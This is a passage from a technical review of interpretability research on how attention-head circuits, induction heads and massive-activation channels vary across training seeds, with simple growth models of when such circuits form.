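Xu's small models are a clearer case of different heads learning the same task. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on simple stories. Some stories contained a secret code word that the model later had to repeat, and all six models learned to do this.

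Xu identified the heads that retrieve the code word from how their outputs changed during training. Before a head learns to do this, its output is similar for every story, and afterwards it varies with the code word. One seed had four such heads, all in the first layer. The other five seeds had four to six each, spread over the last three layers.

These five runs also show that a head's number means little from one run to another. Across the ten pairs of runs, the selected heads coincide five times. The chance formula predicts 5.1, given 16 heads per layer and the number of heads each run used in each layer. The total is close to chance even though head 13 in the last layer was selected in three of the five runs.

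Ablation makes the difference between the first-layer run and one of the others less clear. The first-layer run is the model whose accuracy collapsed when Xu removed four heads at once. Removing all 32 heads in its last two layers had almost no effect. In the other run, removing its own selected heads lowered accuracy from 53 to 27 per cent. But removing the first-layer heads with the same numbers as in the first run lowered it just as much, to 25 per cent. (A figure caption in the paper describes such cross-seed ablations as harmless, which contradicts this result.)

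Xu concludes that both runs use these four heads and that the second run also uses later ones. But the four heads were chosen in a different run, and a head's number in one run should have no relation to its role in another. Removing any four first-layer heads from the second run might have done the same damage. The random control for that run covered only the last two layers, so the obvious next step would be to test random sets of first-layer heads.

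### Massive activations and rotated features

The identity of some parts other than heads also depends on the seed. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied the few numbers in a transformer's hidden state that grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These large values appear at one token, usually the first, which then receives much of the model's attention whatever the text. Each position in the hidden state's list of numbers is called a channel.

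| Pythia-410M run | Three largest channels |
|---|---|
| Original | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The three runs share no channels. If each run's three channels were drawn at random from the 1,024 available, two runs would share an average of 3 × 3 / 1,024, or about 0.01, channels, so the result is consistent with the seed determining the channels at random.

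In one 410-million-parameter run, the three channels that were largest at the end of training, at step 143,000, had held the top three places since about step 4,000. In a 51-million-parameter model that the team trained, the largest channel changed twice before settling by about step 5,000. The role appears in every run, and in these two runs the same channels filled it from early in training onward. The team does not compare when this happened across seeds of Pythia-410M, so it isn't clear whether that timing is also regular.

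McCann's work on Pythia suggests that the coordinates of the whole hidden state may be just as arbitrary. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks in which an encoder detects the few features active in a hidden state and a decoder rebuilds the state by adding up one direction per feature. In the middle layers of nine Pythia-70M seeds, at least 99 per cent of the features in one run had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction in another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93.

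Yet an autoencoder trained on one run usually failed on the others. Its success is measured by

explained variance = 1 − (squared reconstruction error) / (squared distance from the average state)

so a score of zero is no better than guessing the average state every time. From the third layer onward, the score on other runs was negative. McCann then calculated the rotation R that brought the second run's hidden states A₂ as close as possible to the first run's states A₁:

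R = the rotation that minimises ‖A₂R − A₁‖

After this one rotation, the explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotation looked random. In d dimensions, the expected distance between a random rotation and no rotation is about √(2d), which is 32.0 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M. The average distance in the experiment was 31.99.

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features correspond. In the small bracket models, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a high score may only show that the rotation aligned the overall shape of the two sets of points. A stricter test checks whether matching features are active on the same words. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation between matching features was almost zero before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 afterwards, which suggests a real but partial match.

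The similar decoder directions are also hard to reconcile with a random rotation, which should leave corresponding directions nearly perpendicular. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many features barely moved during training. Training them from different starting weights would be a simple way to test this.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares development at a coarser scale and finds a common large-scale structure across four seeds. Individual heads, channels or coordinates can still differ between seeds, because the finding concerns the model's overall organisation.

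### Turnover within one run

The heads in a circuit can change during training even when the seed is fixed. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the training of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, a model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. When the induction circuit first formed, its overlap with the final circuit was only 0.29 to 0.33.

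Xu also reports that two thirds of the final circuit was in place within the first 2 per cent of training. These figures are compatible because many of the early heads later dropped out. For example, if the final circuit has three heads and the early circuit had five, including two of those three, then two thirds of the final circuit was present early. But the two circuits share only two of their six distinct heads, an overlap of 0.33.

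Some of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token, and no longer mattered for copying. Others became duplicate-token heads, which still mattered because copying depends on detecting the repeat. The screen missed these duplicate-token heads, so the working circuit changed less than the overlap suggests. Tigges and colleagues similarly found that the algorithm stayed stable while the heads carrying it out changed.

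The rate of turnover varies. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that the same five induction heads in a GPT-2 model met the threshold before and after 8,000 further steps of training on a different collection of web text. That model was already well trained, the extra training was short, and the new text was similar to the old, so the result is weak evidence about turnover just after a transition.

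Researchers who compare one run at its transition with another at the end of training may mistake this turnover for an effect of the seed. Comparing the two runs, each soon after its own transition, avoids the problem. A second comparison at the end of training would show whether the circuits become more similar or more different.

The same study dates the formation of the induction circuit in models trained on different corpora. In Pythia-1B, trained on the Pile, the circuit formed by 6.3 billion tokens, or within the first 2.1 per cent of training. OLMo-1B, which Xu lists as trained on DCLM, had not met the criterion at 10 billion tokens but had by 23 billion, so its circuit formed at least 3.7 billion tokens later than Pythia-1B's. OLMoE, also listed as trained on DCLM, had the circuit by 20 billion tokens, but this is its earliest public checkpoint, so the circuit may have formed sooner.

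The corpus may not explain why the OLMo-1B circuit appeared late, because the model also has twice as many heads as Pythia-1B and a different design. The criterion could matter too, since Xu counts a head only once its selectivity reaches 50. Aoyama and colleagues judged that OLMo's induction heads had probably formed by four billion tokens, and weaker heads could have been copying well before they reached Xu's threshold. Plotting the selectivity of the strongest heads at every early checkpoint would show whether the OLMo circuit started late or only grew slowly.

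## What it means when the timing agrees but the circuit differs

Trott found that runs from different seeds can develop previous-token heads at about the same step but in different places. This can happen if the data and training recipe determine how fast any head can learn the role, while chance determines which head learns it.

### A race between heads

The following small model is an illustration, not a description of a real transformer. Suppose several heads could take on the same role, and the random starting weights give each of them a slight tendency towards it, a signal of size a. A stronger signal makes further strengthening more useful, so the signal grows by the same fraction r at every step:

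signal after t steps = a · e^(r·t)

The transition happens when the leading head reaches a level c:

t = ln(c / a) / r

With r = 0.01 per step, c = 1 and a = 0.001, the leading head's signal takes about 691 steps to grow from a to c. If it had started twice as large, it would take about 621 steps, or 10 per cent fewer. Halving r would double the time to about 1,382 steps. The seed therefore determines which head wins but has little effect on when the transition happens, because the time depends on the logarithm of a. The data and recipe affect the timing through r.

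The timing varies even less when there are many candidate heads. Suppose each head's signal is the absolute value of a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001. With one candidate head, the middle 90 per cent of seeds would reach the transition between steps 623 and 968. With 144 candidates, the number of heads in Pythia-160M, the range would be steps 564 to 607. The range is narrower because the largest of 144 draws is nearly the same size in every seed, even though chance still determines which head gets it.

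Adding more heads would change the median date only slightly. With the 384 heads of Pythia-410M, it would move from step 587 to step 577. This fits with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that model size has no strong effect on the timing of induction heads.

### Theories of learning from small weights

Exponential growth follows from how networks multiply weights. If the useful output is the product of two small weights, u and v, the gradient on u is proportional to v and the gradient on v is proportional to u. If they start equal, each grows at a rate proportional to its own size. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solved the learning equations for deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, and found long plateaus followed by rapid transitions. The training data determined the rate of learning in these networks. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023),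 the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely related to its singular value, which measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs.

For attention, *Focus and Dilution* (2026) derives a first stage whose length grows with log(1/ε), the same logarithm as in the illustration, where ε is the size of the starting weights. But during this stage the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, stay about as small as they started, so the formula's closest published match describes a period before any attention pattern has formed.

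Other theories describe how some attention heads outgrow others during training. In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024), one head per task grows rapidly while the others stay small. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) shows that heads with nearly identical starting weights develop together for a limited time.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, connect the growth rate to specific statistics of the text. Their simplified transformers can predict the next token either by copying from the context or by memorising which token usually follows which. The models memorise first, and this weakens the gradient that builds the induction circuit. What remains of the gradient is the fraction

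f + (1 − f) · v

Here f is the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and v is how often a common token has an unusual successor. If both are 0.1, the fraction is 0.19, and multiplying r by it in the illustration would delay the transition from step 691 to about step 3,640. Musat and colleagues also prove that, when contexts are long, the gradient is proportional to how often the relevant pair occurs in the context. Twice as many repeats would double r and halve the number of steps before the transition.

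Evidence from natural text only partly agrees. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, more repetition made the induction score climb more steeply, but the climb did not start detectably sooner. If repetition only raised r, the climb should also have started sooner. Either the shift was too small to detect or something else sets the start of the climb.

Musat and colleagues also tested which circuit wins. They trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, so an induction circuit could use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The starting weights determined which circuit won, but it was not always the one whose weights started largest. A large starting value for a weight used only by the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to help the circuit in layers 1 and 3. The team suggests that these two circuits help each other because they share the first head, while the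 circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. Real candidate circuits are therefore less independent than the illustration assumes.

### How induction heads race

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, observed such a race in small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each. Each input showed two handwritten characters with labels, then a third character of the same kind as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the model could only get them from the context. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent while the model guessed between the two labels, then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent.

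All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour, and head 3 became the strongest. Singh and colleagues then trained the model again from the same starting weights, with only one second-layer head active at a time. Every head could learn the task alone, but the transition came at different times, earliest with head 3 and always later than in the full model. The team suggests that the heads race to reduce the loss, an idea taken from *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022).

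The other heads did not emerge in the order predicted by how fast each learned alone. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model but the third slowest when trained alone, so the other heads probably changed how fast it learned. Across five initialization seeds, heads that learned faster alone tended to become stronger in the full model, but the correlation was only moderate. Changing the data order made little or no difference, which supports the idea that the starting weights determine which head becomes strongest, at least in this task.

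### When the seed moves the date

Singh and colleagues also found out why the transition was abrupt. They held some of the model's computations at their ideal form from the start of training and let the rest learn. This revealed three parts:

- the first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward
- the second layer matches the current character to the earlier one
- the second layer copies the label to the output

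When the model had to learn only the second or third part, the loss fell fairly smoothly. Learning all three together produced the plateau and the sudden drop.

The illustration can include this. If n parts multiply together and all have the same small size x, each grows in proportion to the product of the others:

dx/dt = r · x^(n−1)

With two parts, this is the exponential growth from before. With three, the date becomes

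t = (1/a − 1/c) / r

The table keeps r = 0.01 and c = 1. The dates for three and four parts are not realistic, but the effect of doubling a is informative. The last column shows how strong a rival head is when the leader reaches full strength, if the rival started 10 per cent behind.

| Parts that multiply | Date if a = 0.001 | Date if a = 0.002 | Rival's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 691 | 621 | 90% |
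| 3 | 99,900 | 49,900 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 50 million | 12.5 million | 0.2% |

More parts therefore produce a clearer winner but make the date more sensitive to the seed. With 144 candidates and three parts, the dates for the middle 90 per cent of seeds would range from step 27,900 to step 43,100, so the latest would be about 1.5 times the earliest. With two parts, the latest was only 8 per cent after the earliest.

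Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, prove a similar result for a simplified attention model with three heads, in which each head's contribution depends on the product of four weights. If the starting weights are small enough, each feature of the input settles in a single head, and each head is equally likely to be the one. The proof guarantees this within a number of steps that grows as log(1/α) / α², where α is the scale of the starting weights. Halving α from 0.01 to 0.005 multiplies this upper limit by about 4.6. The limit grows much faster than a logarithm, though settling may take fewer steps than the limit allows.

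The scale of the starting weights is part of the training recipe, because the weights are drawn from the same distribution for every seed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that this scale can also change the growth rate, so a and r are not fully separate.

The date can also vary widely if the starting signal is almost absent. Each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and these random pushes may be larger than the signal's pull. Growth then can't start until chance produces a usable signal. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes heads that first have to escape a saddle point, a flat region of the loss where no head has specialised. The random initialization determines how far they start from that point in the useful direction.

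### Do the variable cases fit?

The copying dates that Baherwani and colleagues measured in Pythia vary much more than the simple model predicts, and some runs never learned to copy. A rare pattern has a small r, which spreads the dates out in absolute terms, but not enough to explain the measured variation. If r were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the range for 144 candidates would be steps 56,400 to 60,700, which is 100 times as wide but still only 7 per cent of the date.

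The version with several parts fits better, because copying needs two kinds of head, and restoring more of the new attention patterns at once raised the probability of the right answer further. It is also plausible that the starting signal is almost absent, since a head that attends evenly to a long text gives the right position only a tiny share of its attention. In an artificial task by the same team, models with the longest inputs made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the team nudged attention towards the right positions, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the input length.

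This doesn't show which explanation is right for Pythia. Three experiments would help:

- Train ten seeds with a working previous-token head supplied from the start. If the need to learn several parts together causes the variation, the dates should move closer together.
- Double the scale of the starting weights. With two parts, the date should move slightly. With three, it should roughly halve, provided the change of scale doesn't also alter r.
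- Change the number of heads while keeping the model's size fixed. If each head searches at random, as Baherwani and colleagues suggest, going from 144 to 384 heads should cut the average wait by more than 60 per cent. In the simple growth model, the date would hardly move.

Induction heads in small models form at less variable times. In the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated, the standard deviation across seeds was between 2 and 16 per cent of the date of formation. With 144 candidates, the illustration gives about 2 per cent for two parts and 13 per cent for three. The match is encouraging but rough, because nobody has measured the starting signals in those models.

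### Is the agreement real?

The Pythia runs share a training recipe, including the learning-rate warm-up, which could explain why their timing agrees. Their checkpoints may also be too far apart to show any differences in timing.

Explaining the similar timing by the shared recipe is consistent with the growth model, because the recipe helps set r. Runs with the same recipe should therefore make the transition at similar times, even if different heads end up forming the circuit. The shared recipe is, however, a valid objection to the claim that the data alone sets the timing.

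The spacing of the checkpoints is a more serious problem. The best answer to it comes from the runs of Aoyama and colleagues, which had a much shorter warm-up. In those runs, the seed changed the timing far less than batch size and context length did, a contrast that widely spaced checkpoints can't produce. But the team did not compare where the heads formed, so the evidence for similar timing with different circuits still comes mainly from Pythia. Retraining a few Pythia seeds for 5,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 50 steps, would show both when and where the heads form in the same runs.

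### Three readings of a circuit difference

Two circuits that look different may contain equivalent parts with different labels, such as the same heads in another order. The massive activations that McClendon and colleagues report may be another example. In a less obvious case, Singh and colleagues froze a fully trained first layer and trained a second layer on top of it. Learning was much faster when the frozen layer came from the same seed as the second layer's starting weights. First layers from other seeds had also learned to attend to the previous token, but they apparently stored the result in different directions, which the second layer had to learn to read.

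Alternatively, the circuits may arrange the same algorithm differently. The three induction circuits of Musat and colleagues all find the earlier token and copy its successor, but they use different layers. Circuits with different arrangements can give the same outputs but respond differently when a head is removed. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, two tasks share a feature that one needs and the other should ignore, so training produces a compromise. All runs give almost exactly the same outputs, but they differ in which features share a head. With probability 4/9, the shared feature ends up in a head that carries nothing else important, and removing that head improves one task and harms the other. In the remaining cases, the same head also carries a feature that at least one task needs, so removing it has a different effect.

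The third possibility is that the circuits implement different algorithms. Singh and colleagues forced a head to attend only to the wrong label, and the model still learned the task. It copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the wrong one.

Timing gives a weak hint about which reading is right. Equivalent heads have the same growth rate, so they should reach the transition at about the same time, while a different algorithm will usually have its own rate. Raising r from 0.01 to 0.012 in the illustration moves the transition from step 691 to step 576. Close agreement is therefore some evidence for a shared algorithm. But two different algorithms can also agree in timing if they share their slowest part, and most public checkpoints are too far apart to show a gap of 115 steps.

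### The clock and the pizza

The best-known example of two algorithms for one task comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas, 2023) describes two circuits for this task, both of which place the numbers around circles. Singh and colleagues compare their label-subtracting circuit with these two.

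The "clock" adds angles. On a 12-hour face, 3 is at 90 degrees and 4 is at 120, and their sum of 210 degrees points to 7. The network can do this by multiplying coordinates, because

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

The "pizza" averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 3 and 4 lies inside the circle in the direction of 105 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 210. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are:

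distance = |cos((x − y) / 2)|

When two numbers are close together on the circle, their midpoint is near the edge and gives a strong signal. When they are opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. A network can get around this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

Both algorithms can therefore reach perfect accuracy, and a test of ordinary sums may not distinguish them. If the network's confidence falls as the numbers on a circle move apart, that is a clue that it uses the pizza algorithm, because this should not happen with the clock algorithm. An input that never occurs in training distinguishes them more clearly. Suppose the first number is 3 and a researcher replaces the second with the centre of the circle. The clock algorithm multiplies by zero, so all answers score equally. The pizza algorithm finds a midpoint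 in the direction of 3, doubles the angle and outputs 6. These are idealised versions, and a trained network may combine them.

The same approach works for other circuits, as the table shows.

| Reading | Unusual inputs | Disabling corresponding parts |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled parts | Same answers and same mistakes | Same effect, once the parts are matched |
| Different arrangement | Similar mistakes, perhaps at different rates | Effects can differ |
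| Different algorithm | Different kinds of mistakes | Some parts may have no counterpart |

The inputs should test each part of the algorithm. Singh and colleagues used new characters to test matching and new pairs of labels to test copying. When they made the label-subtracting head slightly imperfect, its performance depended more on which labels appeared together, so comparing mistakes across label pairs could reveal a circuit that subtracts labels. Agreement on unusual inputs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two algorithms may differ only on inputs that nobody has tried.

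### What follows for practice

The timing of a transition can carry over to a new run even when the attention heads involved differ. If the data and training recipe stay the same, an earlier run reasonably predicts the timing of an early transition such as the formation of induction heads. The prediction's margin of error should come from the spread between seeds. One earlier run is a poor predictor for late, variable abilities such as copying a long number series.

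The heads have to be found again in each run, which matters to anyone who edits models by removing them. Nguyen and colleagues removed at most three heads from SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, and its arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent on questions they had not used to choose the heads. In a copy trained from another seed, heads with the same numbers might have nothing to do with arithmetic.

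Monitoring should therefore look for a function wherever it appears in the model. For induction heads, this means running the repeated-string test on every head, not only on those that mattered in an earlier run. Removing one head at a time is not enough. When Singh and colleagues removed their strongest induction head, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point because the others made up for it, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. Leaving only one head active at a time showed much more clearly what each could do.

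Similar timing also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on new inputs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, models trained on the same sentences with different random seeds learned opposite rules for forming questions, and the difference appeared only on sentences unlike the training examples. A developer who wants to rely on an ability should test each new model on inputs where the plausible algorithms give different answers, even if the transition happened when expected.
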